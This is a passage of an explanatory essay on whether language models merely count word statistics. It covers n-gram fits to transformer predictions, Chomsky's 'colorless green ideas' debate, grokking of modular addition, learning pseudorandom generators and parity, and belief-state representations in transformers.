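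He calls his account descriptive, not explanatory, because it doesn't predict in advance which rule will fit or why. In one story, after "Roxy loved to", the transformer predicted "play", and so did a rule that used "loved to" and the full stop before the name but allowed any token in place of the name. The rule is a simple count, but something in the network had to produce a prediction that fits this rule here and a different one a few words later. If that selection takes a sophisticated calculation, the simple rules leave out most of what the network does, which matters a great deal when deciding whether to call it "statistical".

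One of his findings helps predict when a rule will fit. He trained the same model five times, changing only the order of the data. Where the five models agreed closely, some n-gram rule usually came close to their prediction, even if the context was rare. Model size made little difference to how often the rules matched the model. On TinyStories, the figure stayed at about 79% from 160 million to 1.4 billion weights, although the larger models predicted the stories better.

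The 79% figure therefore doesn't show that language models are n-gram models, and Nguyen doesn't claim it does. He considers it clear that leading models go well beyond such rules, and cites a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics as an example. He speculates that similar rules might work on categories of words instead of individual tokens. Still, plain backing off matched more than half of a small model's predictions on children's stories, so counts describe a good part of its behavior.

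### Simple frequencies come first

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) followed up this work in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They took about 1,400 snapshots of models during training. The models had 14 million to 12 billion weights and included two kinds of network other than transformers. Instead of choosing a new rule for every context, they fitted a single formula to each snapshot. It estimates the log-probability of a word from three quantities: how common the word is, how probable it is given the four words before it, and how similar its meaning is to that of the context.

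This formula fitted best early in training, when it accounted for between 86% and 98% of the variation in a model's predictions. At that point the predictions mostly followed the frequencies of single words. They then shifted toward the frequencies of word pairs, and later of longer sequences. Nguyen saw the same progression in his models. The formula fitted less well as training continued, especially for the largest models, but from soon after the start it always accounted for at least half of the variation.

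The 98% figure does not describe finished models. The largest models began to beat the smaller ones on standard benchmarks late in training, when the formula fitted them least, so their advantage probably comes from something the formula doesn't capture. But even then, models gave common words more probability than the longer sequences justified.

A close fit also doesn't show that a network uses counts. A word that has often followed a phrase will probably follow it again, so the predictions of any competent reader, human or machine, will correlate with n-gram frequencies. Michaelov and colleagues cite more direct evidence from studies of networks' internals, which found neurons dedicated to particular n-grams, and parts of the Pythia models that make predictions from word pairs and persist throughout training. So something close to counting does seem to be part of how these networks make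 predictions.

### Chomsky's green ideas

Linguists were arguing about the limits of counting long before there were transformers. In 1957 Noam Chomsky compared two strings of words:

1. Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
2. Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Chomsky wrote that it was fair to assume that neither string, nor any part of it, had ever occurred in English discourse, so any statistical model would have to rule out both "on identical grounds". But English speakers recognize the first as grammatical but meaningless and the second as a jumble. He concluded that being grammatical cannot be the same as being statistically close to English.

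The computer scientist Fernando Pereira replied in *Formal grammar and information theory* (2000) that the argument tacitly assumes a statistical model must give a probability of zero to whatever it hasn't encountered. Raw ratios of counts do this, but smoothing gives unseen events a probability above zero. One of the earliest smoothing methods, due to Turing and Good, had appeared in print in 1953.

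Pereira also tried the two strings on a model trained on newspaper text. It predicts each word only from the one before, but does so through 16 hidden classes:

P(next | current) = Σ P(next | class) × P(class | current), summed over the classes

Training finds the classes that fit the text best, and words that occur in similar surroundings tend to share classes. If "green" often comes before words that are used like "ideas", then "green ideas" gets a reasonable probability even if the pair never occurred in the training text. The classes also make the model much smaller. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, it needs about 1.6 million numbers, while a full table of word pairs needs 2.5 billion. The model made Chomsky's first string about 200,000 times as probable as the second.

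Linguists have largely conceded this point. Jon Sprouse and colleagues (2018) grant that the argument fails for these two strings, and report that a trigram comparison also favors the first by a factor of about 38. They still doubt that a theory of grammar can be based on the probabilities of word strings.

Pereira refuted the claim about "any statistical model" using a model that was more than a table of word frequencies. It learned only from which words stood next to each other, and it learned, among other things, groups of words that behave alike. These groups roughly resemble categories such as noun and adjective.

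Chomsky's conclusion that grammar and probability are different things has held up better. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026), the linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald give an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It assigned the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹. The grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" got about 2⁻⁵⁵, which is about 64 times lower, because "crustaceans" and "expired" are rare words.

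A fairer test changes only one word. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that handles agreement should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. An n-gram model needs a span of at least five words to connect "keys" with the verb, and researchers can insert more words between them until they are too far apart for the model's span. Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2 assigned the correct verb a higher probability in all but a few kinds of sentence. They also caution that some grammar tests are less strict. A simple n-gram model does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, a widely used set of paired sentences, because BLiMP's designers did not control for the frequency of word sequences.

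### The String Statistics Strawman

Futrell and Mahowald's article drew 25 commentaries, many of them critical. In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), they describe an argument that they think lies behind much of the criticism, and call it the String Statistics Strawman. It goes roughly like this:

1. Language is a system that generates sentences from structured representations.
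2. Language models, like Markov models, are statistical models trained on strings of words.
3. Linguists have known since 1957 that the surface statistics of strings are not enough to characterize such a system.
4. Therefore language models do not model language in this sense.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because step 2 is about the models' training data, while step 4 is about what they learned from it. Futrell and Mahowald compare this inference to concluding that people can represent only sound patterns because they learn language from sounds.

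*Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models are useless for linguistics. It describes them as probabilistic analyses of "flattened" strings of words, and therefore nothing new, since the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov published a probabilistic analysis of vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* in 1913. According to the paper, the models' probabilistic nature contrasts completely with the recursive function the human mind uses to build structures within structures.

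A grammar can be recursive and also assign probabilities to strings. For example, a noun phrase might contain another noun phrase with probability 0.2 and contain none with probability 0.8. The structure of "the key to the cabinet in the hall", read as three nested noun phrases, then has probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. Futrell and Mahowald agree that only experiments can settle whether a given transformer has learned anything like this grammar.

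Bolhuis and colleagues also argue from experiments that people cannot naturally acquire "impossible" languages, whose rules depend on counting positions in a sentence, while language models learn them just as well as real ones. Futrell, Mahowald and others had found that models learn English better than scrambled versions of it. Bolhuis and colleagues reply that the hardest version had its words in random order and so was not a language, and that in two later studies models did not distinguish normal from reversed English.

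If the results on reversed English hold up, they are a good reason to doubt that the models learn as children do, but they are not evidence that the models merely count. The probability of a text is the same whether one calculates it from front to back or from back to front, so a perfect predictor would have the same loss in both directions, however much structure it used.

In *Machine yearning* (2026), one of the commentaries, Elliot Murphy and colleagues rely more on the models' mistakes. They cite a study in which models accepted "Eight eighteen resigned seventeen this eight twenty-one any ten warning" as a grammatical sentence, and other studies that found models were biased toward linear order over deeper structure. They conclude that the models capture "certain statistical regularities" but not the principles of grammar, and that fluency is not competence. Such failures are relevant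 evidence, so this argument does not depend on the strawman. But some of the tests are doubtful. In earlier work, Murphy and colleagues had asked models whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical if "glart" can mean both a group of aliens and the action of pleasing. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, weren't sure how to answer, but found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer. A model may also handle explicit questions about grammar differently from ordinary writing.

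Two experiments on forming questions are a better test. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is", which belongs to the main clause. A learner that goes by position would move the first and get "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" In 2018 McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks, an older type, learned a rule based on position. Futrell and Mahowald report that in 2025 Ahuja and colleagues trained language models on the same data with a more realistic training objective, and these models learned the rule based on structure.

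## Can a network learn a rule that leaves no trace in simple frequencies?

Experiments on English can seldom rule out that a network is relying on simple counts, because almost any rule of grammar also affects which words tend to occur together. Researchers have therefore trained networks on artificial tasks designed to make such counts useless. The best studied is modular addition. In addition modulo 5, for example, the only numbers are 0 to 4, and the answer is the remainder after dividing the ordinary sum by 5, so 3 + 4 gives 2.

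### Addition modulo 5

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each answer occurs in 5 of the 25 sums, so someone who knows neither number has a 20% chance of guessing right. Each row and column contains every answer exactly once, so knowing one of the two numbers leaves the chance at 20%. Counts of whole triples, such as "3, 4, 2", give the right answer for any sum in the training data but no information about sums outside it.

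Counting does worse than guessing on a held-out sum. Suppose the training data contain every sum modulo 5 except 3 + 4. An n-gram model would back off to the sums that share one of the two numbers. The remaining sums that start with 3 have the answers 3, 4, 0 and 1, and those that end with 4 have the answers 4, 0, 1 and 3. The correct answer, 2, is in neither group, so the model gives it a probability of zero. Smoothing would raise this a little, but 2 would still come last.

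A cleverer system could use the gap as a clue and find the answer by elimination, but this works much less well when many sums are missing. If the system had a random 30% of the sums modulo 113 to learn from, elimination would on average leave about 56 possible answers to a new sum.

### What Nanda's transformer computes

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer adds modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. They trained the network on 30% of these, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input showed that 7 comes after 6.

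The network soon got every training sum right, while its accuracy on held-out sums stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, held-out accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

The finished network treats numbers as angles. If the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 sit at equal distances around a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and the wrapping takes care of itself because a full turn changes nothing. Nanda and colleagues describe three steps:

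1. The network converts *a* and *b* into the sines and cosines of the angles 2π*ka*/*p* and 2π*kb*/*p*. The frequency *k* is the number of times the sequence 0, 1, 2, … goes around the circle before it returns to its start.
2. It combines products of these to get the sine and cosine of the angle for *a* + *b*, as in the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
3. It gives each candidate answer *c* the score cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*).

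For 3 + 4 modulo 5 with *k* = 1, the angles are 216° and 288°. The cosine of their sum is (−0.809 × 0.309) − (−0.588 × −0.951) = −0.809, and a similar calculation gives a sine of 0.588. These belong to 144°, which is the angle for 2. The scores are:

| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |

The highest score goes to the correct answer, and the calculation doesn't depend on having encountered 3 + 4 before.

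Modulo 113, one frequency isn't enough in practice. With *k* = 1, an answer off by one would score 0.998, while the correct answer would score 1. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer gets 5 and an answer off by one gets about −2, because numbers that are neighbors at one frequency can be far apart at another.

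The team tested whether the network uses the wave patterns in its weights or whether they are just a byproduct. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output made the loss much worse. Removing everything except these frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, although it was already tiny. In the layer before the output, ten directions in the activations carry the sine and cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss. Deleting them and keeping the rest raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

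This is strong evidence that the network relies on the procedure. The description isn't quite complete, since 79 of the 512 units in that layer didn't fit a single-frequency formula well. But replacing the other 433 with their formulas left the accuracy unchanged.

### A short procedure and a long table

The transformer had more than 200,000 weights, enough to store 3,830 answers, and at first it did something like that. Nanda and colleagues measured throughout training how well the network did with only the five frequencies and without them. For the first 1,400 passes, it memorized. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the procedure gradually took over on the training sums, although held-out accuracy hardly changed. After that, the memorized answers faded and held-out accuracy jumped.

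The table and the procedure both fit the training data perfectly, so the data don't explain why the network switched. The switch seems to come from weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks all the weights unless keeping them large lowers the loss. A table needs more weight for each additional sum, while the procedure needs about the same total weight however many sums it covers. Without weight decay or some other form of regularization, these networks didn't grok. With enough data, accuracy on training and held-out sums rose together.

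*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of networks, reports that Varma and colleagues used an account along these lines to correctly predict two effects. In "ungrokking", a network that has learned the procedure goes back to memorizing when training continues on a much smaller set of examples. In "semi-grokking", the delayed improvement stops partway. The predictions were good tests of the account because nobody had observed either effect before.

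The difference in length grows quickly with the modulus. A full table for addition modulo 1,009 has more than a million entries, about 80 times as many as for 113, but the number of frequencies needed hardly grows. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proves that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones, and reports that trained networks of several designs followed this pattern.

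### Do all such networks use one algorithm?

In 2023 Zhong and colleagues argued that networks can learn two different algorithms for modular addition. They used the name Clock for the one Nanda's team had found and Pizza for a new one. The Pizza adds the two points on the circle as if they were arrows from the center, which gives an arrow that points midway between them. For 3 and 4 modulo 5, the midpoint is 252°. Doubling that gives 504°, or 144° after subtracting a full turn, which is again the angle for 2.

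In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reexamined trained networks that Zhong's team had published. They found that the supposed Clock network had nearly the same activation pattern as the Pizza network, a flat disc of the kind produced by adding vectors, and concluded that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

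If they are right, the second of Nanda's three steps needs correcting. Each unit starts from a sum of two waves, one for each number, and any products come from what the unit does to that sum. Squaring the sum, for example, would produce a term containing the product *xy*, since (*x* + *y*)² = *x*² + 2*xy* + *y*². The units in most of these networks instead set negative values to zero, which has a broadly similar effect.

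A single unit of this kind is inaccurate on its own, because it also produces the unwanted terms *x*² and *y*². *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how many such units together produce the right answer. During training, each unit settles on one frequency, which depends on its random starting weights. Units with the same frequency have waves that start at evenly spread points on the circle. When the network adds up their outputs, most of the errors cancel, much as in a majority vote. With squaring units, two false peaks remain at *a* + *a* and *b* + *b*, each half as high as the true one. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the false peaks are at 1 and 3, and the highest peak is still at the correct answer, 2.

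McCracken and colleagues propose that all these networks use approximate versions of one algorithm, the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows the answer down to a group of numbers, and only the correct answer fits all the groups well.

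Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, varied the training method instead of the network. With some methods, the network never got beyond memorizing. On addition modulo 31, all the others led to the same sine-and-cosine algorithm, but it was spread over the equivalent of 154 of 256 units in one version and 254 in another. They found no Pizza computation. This may not conflict with the earlier result, because their network received the two numbers through separate inputs, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had found that such networks form a torus instead of the disc.

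Whether this counts as one algorithm or several depends on how detailed the description is. But none of these studies suggests that networks pass the held-out test by looking up answers in a table.

### Pseudorandom numbers

Computers often need numbers that look random, and they usually produce them with a fixed rule. A linear congruential generator, one of the simplest, multiplies the current number by *a*, adds *c*, and takes the remainder modulo *m*. With *a* = 5, *c* = 3 and *m* = 16, starting from 1, it gives

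1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6

and then repeats. Every number from 0 to 15 occurs exactly once per cycle, so their frequencies are of no use for prediction.

Permuted congruential generators keep the current number hidden, scramble its binary digits, and output only some of them. The numerical software library NumPy uses one by default. The designers of such generators want the output to pass statistical tests of randomness, so the generators are an interesting test for a supposedly statistical learner.

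Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences from these generators and tested them on sequences with values of *a* and *c* that had not occurred in training. The model's weights were fixed during testing, so it had to infer a new generator's behavior from the earlier numbers in the sequence. For *m* = 2¹⁶, each output was one of 256 numbers, so a random guess would be right 0.4% of the time. Models trained on a single type of generator reached nearly perfect accuracy after seeing 128 numbers in a sequence. One model trained on several types at once did less well, reaching over 90% after 512 numbers, partly because it also had to distinguish between the types.

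The model can't do this by copying an earlier cycle, because the hidden number takes 65,536 steps to repeat. A table of short output sequences wouldn't help much either, because what follows a given sequence depends on *a* and *c*. In a related test on simpler generators, the model received only the highest binary digit of each number and still predicted the next digit with 95% accuracy by the 256th position.

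The models' accuracy jumped at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which suggests that they used regularities in the binary digits. They probably didn't work out *a* and *c* as a mathematician would. In the sequence above, odd and even numbers alternate, so the last binary digit repeats every two steps, and the last two digits together repeat every four. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (Tao, Doshi and colleagues, 2025) found that transformers trained on linear congruential generators like this one exploit these repetitions. The networks look back 2, 4, 8 or more steps, copy the low digits, and use the longer steps to simplify the prediction of the higher ones. To do this, they developed an internal version of binary notation, although each number was given to them as an arbitrary token. This is more than counting, but it relies on a weakness of the generator, the short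 cycles in its low digits.

Scrambling is supposed to hide this weakness. Tao and Barkeshli think that some of it survives, though they have not identified the exact patterns.

Larger moduli are also harder to learn. To exceed 90% accuracy, a model needed to see about ½√*m* numbers in context, where *m* is the modulus. That is 128 numbers for *m* = 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for *m* = 2²², the largest modulus in the study. From 2²⁰ upward, the models learned only with the help of training data from smaller moduli. If the same relationship held for NumPy's generator, which has a modulus of 2¹²⁸, a model would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ numbers in context, far too many to be feasible.

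The small generators were also easier to predict than the phrase "designed to pass statistical tests" suggests. Tao and Barkeshli mention that generators of this family need a hidden number of roughly 49 binary digits to pass BigCrush, a demanding set of tests, whereas theirs had at most 22. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can learn rules that simple frequency counts don't reveal, but not that it can predict sequences that also pass the best statistical tests.

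### Kearns's statistical queries

Computer scientists have a precise theory of what can be learned from averages alone. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) describes a learning algorithm that cannot look at individual examples and can only request the probability that an example has some property, such as "the third digit is 1 and the label is 0". The reply may be off by up to a tolerance τ. The property can be anything reasonably quick to check, but the algorithm may not make an enormous number of requests or require extreme precision. Kearns wanted learning to rest on "the global statistical properties of large samples", partly because such an algorithm can also cope with some wrong labels in the data.

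This gives "statistical" an exact meaning, but it describes how a system learns rather than what it ends up with. Many useful rules can be learned this way, but parity is the standard exception. Each example is a string of *n* zeros and ones, and the label is 1 if the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd, and 0 if it is even. This is addition modulo 2, except that the learner doesn't know which digits to add. The Random-Random-XOR process, which emits two random bits and then their parity, is a small version for sequences.

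Take strings of three bits, with the first and third as the secret positions. A learner that guesses "first and second" will match the label on exactly half of the eight strings, even though one of its two positions is right. Every other wrong guess also scores exactly half, and only the correct one scores 100%. Reyzin (2020) explains in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* that all 2ⁿ parity rules on n bits are uncorrelated with one another, so a nearly correct guess scores no better than one that is completely wrong.

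Kearns proved that cleverer queries don't help. If someone picks the secret positions at random, the variance of the true reply to any query is at most 1/2ⁿ⁺². For 100 bits, the true reply typically varies by less than 10⁻¹⁵ from one secret to another. Any realistic tolerance is far larger than that, so the learner would receive practically the same replies whatever the secret was.

With access to the individual examples, the problem is easy. Let *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ be 1 for positions that matter and 0 for those that don't. Three examples from the same rule give three equations, modulo 2:

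- 110 has label 1, so *s*₁ + *s*₂ = 1
- 011 has label 1, so *s*₂ + *s*₃ = 1
- 111 has label 0, so *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the last gives *s*₃ = 1, and then *s*₂ = 0 and *s*₁ = 1. For 100 bits, a little over 100 random examples are usually enough.

This method fails if some labels are wrong, because one false equation can spoil the solution. In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a method that handles wrong labels and needs less time than any statistical query algorithm could, though it is still very slow for long strings. Whether a fast method exists remains open, according to *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026), and some cryptographic schemes depend on there being none.

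Modular addition leaves a trace in an average, though not in a simple one. The average of cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/5) is 1 over all correct sums modulo 5 and 0 over random triples. Parity leaves an equally strong trace in the average for the correct set of positions. But there are only 56 distinct frequencies to try modulo 113, compared with about 10³⁰ sets of positions in a string of 100 bits. Parity is so hard because the learner has to know which average to take, and no other average helps to find it.

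### Gradient descent on parity

Neural networks also learn largely from averages, because each training step usually uses the average loss over a batch of examples. Kearns's theorem might therefore seem to apply to them directly.

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues proved in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) that what a network can learn depends on batch size and rounding. If the batches are large and the program rounds coarsely, training is no more powerful than statistical queries. If the rounding is fine enough, training can imitate any method that learns from individual examples, including solving equations. With batches of 500, rounding errors below about 1/4,000 would suffice. But the result for fine rounding relies on networks designed for the purpose, with one part effectively programmed in advance, so we can conclude little from it about ordinary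 networks.

Ordinary networks can learn parity if only a few bits matter. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of networks on strings of up to 30 bits, of which two, three or four mattered. With a suitable learning rate, all of them solved the problem in at least a fifth of the attempts. The number of steps grew roughly as the string length raised to a power proportional to the number of relevant bits, which is close to the limit for statistical queries.

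The error usually stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly, much as in grokking. Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that the relevant positions receive slightly larger adjustments from the start, and that training amplifies this difference long before the error falls. This is possible because a unit with random starting weights already responds to a mixture of many parity rules, including, faintly, the correct one. If the networks had been searching at random, some runs should have succeeded early, but the researchers found none that did in a million runs.

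That faint signal shrinks quickly as the rule depends on more positions. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, point out that Kearns's theorem shows only that some parity rule must be hard for any given algorithm, not that a particular one is, such as the parity of all the bits in the string. They proved that such a rule is hard to learn for a simple network with standard random starting weights and a slightly noisy form of gradient descent. The number of steps needed grows exponentially with the number of relevant bits, although a network with one more hidden unit than there are relevant bits could compute the rule perfectly.

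A network may be able to represent a short procedure and still have no practical way of learning it. Gradient descent has this limit because it learns through averages. In this respect the word "statistical" is informative, and people who reject it altogether lose that information.

Intermediate steps can make the task much easier. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) uses a chain of parity problems in which each answer depends on three bits, one of which comes from an earlier step. Once the learner knows that bit, only two unknown positions remain, and the number of examples it needs grows roughly in proportion to the length of the string. With three unknown positions, researchers expect the number of training steps to grow with the square of the length. What a network can learn therefore depends on whether the data include the intermediate steps or only the final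 answer.

### Toy tasks and dense data

A fair objection is that modular addition is nothing like language, because it has one exact rule, no ambiguity, and an unusually dense set of examples. Nanda's transformer trained on 30% of all possible inputs, Sager and colleagues used 60%, and He and colleagues mostly used all of them. A language model trains on only a tiny fraction of possible sentences. Results on ungrokking strengthen this objection because they show that a network may stick to memorizing when examples are scarce.

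The pseudorandom generators are a partial answer. For *m* = 2¹⁶, there are more than 500 million suitable pairs of *a* and *c*. Tao and Barkeshli trained on about a million of them, or 0.2%, and that was enough for accurate predictions with new values. But the training set covered 1,024 different values each of *a* and *c*, and the data were far more orderly than text because every sequence followed the same kind of rule.

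There is some evidence that networks trained to do more than modular addition can also learn the modular-addition circuit. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a model that had to look up the values of variables before adding them. One of its units closely matched the wave pattern that theory predicts for modular addition alone. According to *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), researchers have found similar wave-like features in large pretrained language models that do arithmetic, though features alone don't establish which procedure such a model follows.

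The objection is a good reason not to conclude from these experiments that language models mostly use exact procedures. Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use many more circuits on much harder tasks, and that their own analysis took a lot of manual work. The objection is a weaker defense of the claim that a system trained to fit examples can only store their frequencies. A small transformer that correctly adds thousands of pairs it never trained on is enough to refute that claim, because the claim is about all systems trained this way.

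## What must a system compute in order to predict as well as possible?

A small network that learns to add shows that training on examples can produce a procedure, but not that training on text must produce one. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that it must if the predictions become good enough. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that predicting well requires understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He first said that this was not statistics, then corrected himself: "Like it is statistics but what is statistics?" In his view, a system can compress the statistics of text only by understanding what in the world produces them, including people's thoughts, feelings and ideas.

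Mathematicians have worked out what a predictor must keep track of to predict as well as possible. Their theory makes part of Sutskever's argument precise, though there is no agreed test for understanding.

### What a predictor has to remember

Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias ten times and gets seven heads. Anyone who wants to predict the next toss needs only the number of heads and the number of tails, because the order in which they came adds nothing. These two counts are therefore a sufficient statistic. In symbols, a summary *s* of the past is sufficient if

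P(future | *s*(past)) = P(future | past)

for every possible future. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, give essentially this condition. The whole past always satisfies it, so the interesting question is how much of the past a predictor can throw away.

For the coin, no method predicts better than counting. This isn't true of the even process, an example that Shalizi, who describes transformers as Markov models, likes to use. The process has two hidden states, "even" and "odd". In the even state, it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability, staying in that state after a 0 and moving to the odd state after a 1. In the odd state, it always emits 1 and returns to the even state. The 1s therefore come in blocks of even length, as in 0 11 0 0 1111 0.

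Two thirds of all tokens are 1s, so a predictor that knows only the overall frequencies gives 1 a probability of 2/3 every time. A much better predictor keeps track of whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd. If it is, the next token must be 1, and otherwise the odds are 50–50. Marzen and Crutchfield (2019), in *Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited*, write the rule for updating this single bit, *h*, when a new token *x* arrives:

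*h*′ = *x*(1 − *h*)

A 0 resets the bit to 0, and a 1 flips it. The tokens 0, 1, 1, 1 set the bit to 0, 1, 0, 1 in turn, so another 1 must follow. The bit is a sufficient statistic of the past, but not a frequency.

Shalizi also cites a theorem that he and James Crutchfield proved in 2001, which is the strongest support for Sutskever's view. If a predictor always gives the right probabilities for the next token, and updates its internal state using only its old state and the latest token, then it has the right probabilities for the entire future. In the even process with *h* = 0, for example, the predictor gives the first 1 a probability of 1/2, updates its state, and then gives the second 1 a probability of 1, so the probability of two 1s in a row is 1/2 times 1. Training only on the next token can therefore produce a system that also has the right probabilities for all later tokens.

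The theorem doesn't apply directly to transformers, because attention can access any earlier token at every step. Teoh and colleagues note that a transformer trained to predict the next token therefore doesn't have to compress the past into a sufficient summary.

### One bit or a longer table

Shalizi doubts that transformers can use the one-bit rule. They accept only a limited number of tokens, so they have no bit that persists indefinitely. He expects larger models with more data to handle the even process with longer and longer contexts, "each as its own special rule", and never to switch to the simple two-state description.

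A table of contexts would predict this source very well. The tokens in a window determine the hidden state unless they are all 1s, which happens one time in 32 with a window of ten tokens. The best predictor with that window has an average loss of about 0.675 bits per token, compared with 0.667 for the one-bit rule. With 20 tokens, the difference shrinks to about 0.0002 bits. The table is wasteful, though, because it has to learn a separate entry for each length of block, and long blocks are rare, whereas the one-bit rule only has to learn the bias of the coin.

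*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies how transformers can keep track of hidden states within their window. Parity takes only one layer. Attention averages over the earlier tokens, which gives the number of 1s, and the rest of the layer converts this number into "odd" or "even". For more complicated rules, a transformer can combine the effects of neighboring tokens. In the even process, a 1 swaps the two states, so two 1s in a row cancel out. Once a layer has worked out the effect of each pair of tokens, the next layer can combine pairs into fours, and ten rounds cover 1,024 tokens. The paper proves that this works for any source with a finite number of states and a fixed update rule, and that the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

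They also trained transformers on 19 tasks of this kind, using sequences of 100 tokens. On every task, the best of 20 attempts got more than 99% of the states right in new sequences. Training used at most a million sequences, but even two kinds of token allow about 10³⁰ sequences of that length, so the networks can't have relied on a table of whole sequences.

But accuracy on parity fell when sequences were longer than in training or contained an unusual number of 1s. Liu, Ash and colleagues think the networks counted the 1s and had learned separately for each count whether it was odd. If so, the networks did learn a table, but one with only about a hundred rows. Recurrent networks, which pass a state from one token to the next, kept perfect accuracy, as did transformers trained to write out the intermediate states.

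Shalizi was right that ordinary transformers tend not to find the rule that works at any length, but wrong to suppose that the only alternative is a list of contexts. The experiments test his claim somewhat indirectly, because most used training data that included the correct state at each position, which a model trained on text never gets.

### Belief states

In the even process, a single 0 reveals the hidden state. Most sources are not so generous, and a predictor can at best assign a probability to each hidden state. This probability distribution is called a belief state. Write it as a row of numbers η, and let T(x) be a table in which row *i*, column *j* holds the probability that a source in state *i* emits the token x and moves to state *j*. When x arrives, the new belief state is

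η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

This formula applies Bayes' rule once per token. For each state, the numerator adds up the probabilities of all the ways the source could have reached it while emitting x. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of these numbers, which is also the probability the predictor gave x. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The Mess3 process has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. At each step, it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then emits a token. State 1 favors A, state 2 favors B and state 3 favors C. The favored token has a probability of 0.85 and the other two have 0.075 each. Before any tokens arrive, all three states have a probability of 1/3, and after an A the belief state is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If a B comes next, the update goes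 as follows:

| Hidden state | Belief after A | After a possible move | Times the probability of B | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.773 | 0.058 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.097 | 0.593 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.009 | 0.052 |

The fourth column adds up to 0.163, the probability that B had before it arrived. Dividing each entry in that column by this sum gives the last column. The predictor should now give A a probability of 0.35, B 0.50 and C 0.15. If B had come first and A second, the probabilities of the first two states would be swapped, so counting the tokens isn't enough.

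Each belief state leads to three others, one for each token that might come next. The belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, when drawn as points in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The source has only three states, but a perfect predictor has to distinguish infinitely many belief states. Prediction can be harder than generation because the predictor has to know how the source works and also infer its current state.

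### A fractal in the activations

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether a network trained only on tokens would represent belief states. They trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from Mess3. For every possible input of up to ten tokens, they recorded the 64 activations at the end of the last layer and calculated the correct belief state. They then fitted a probe, a simple model that reads a property off a network's activations. Their linear probe estimated the probability of each hidden state as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The estimates formed the fractal when plotted.

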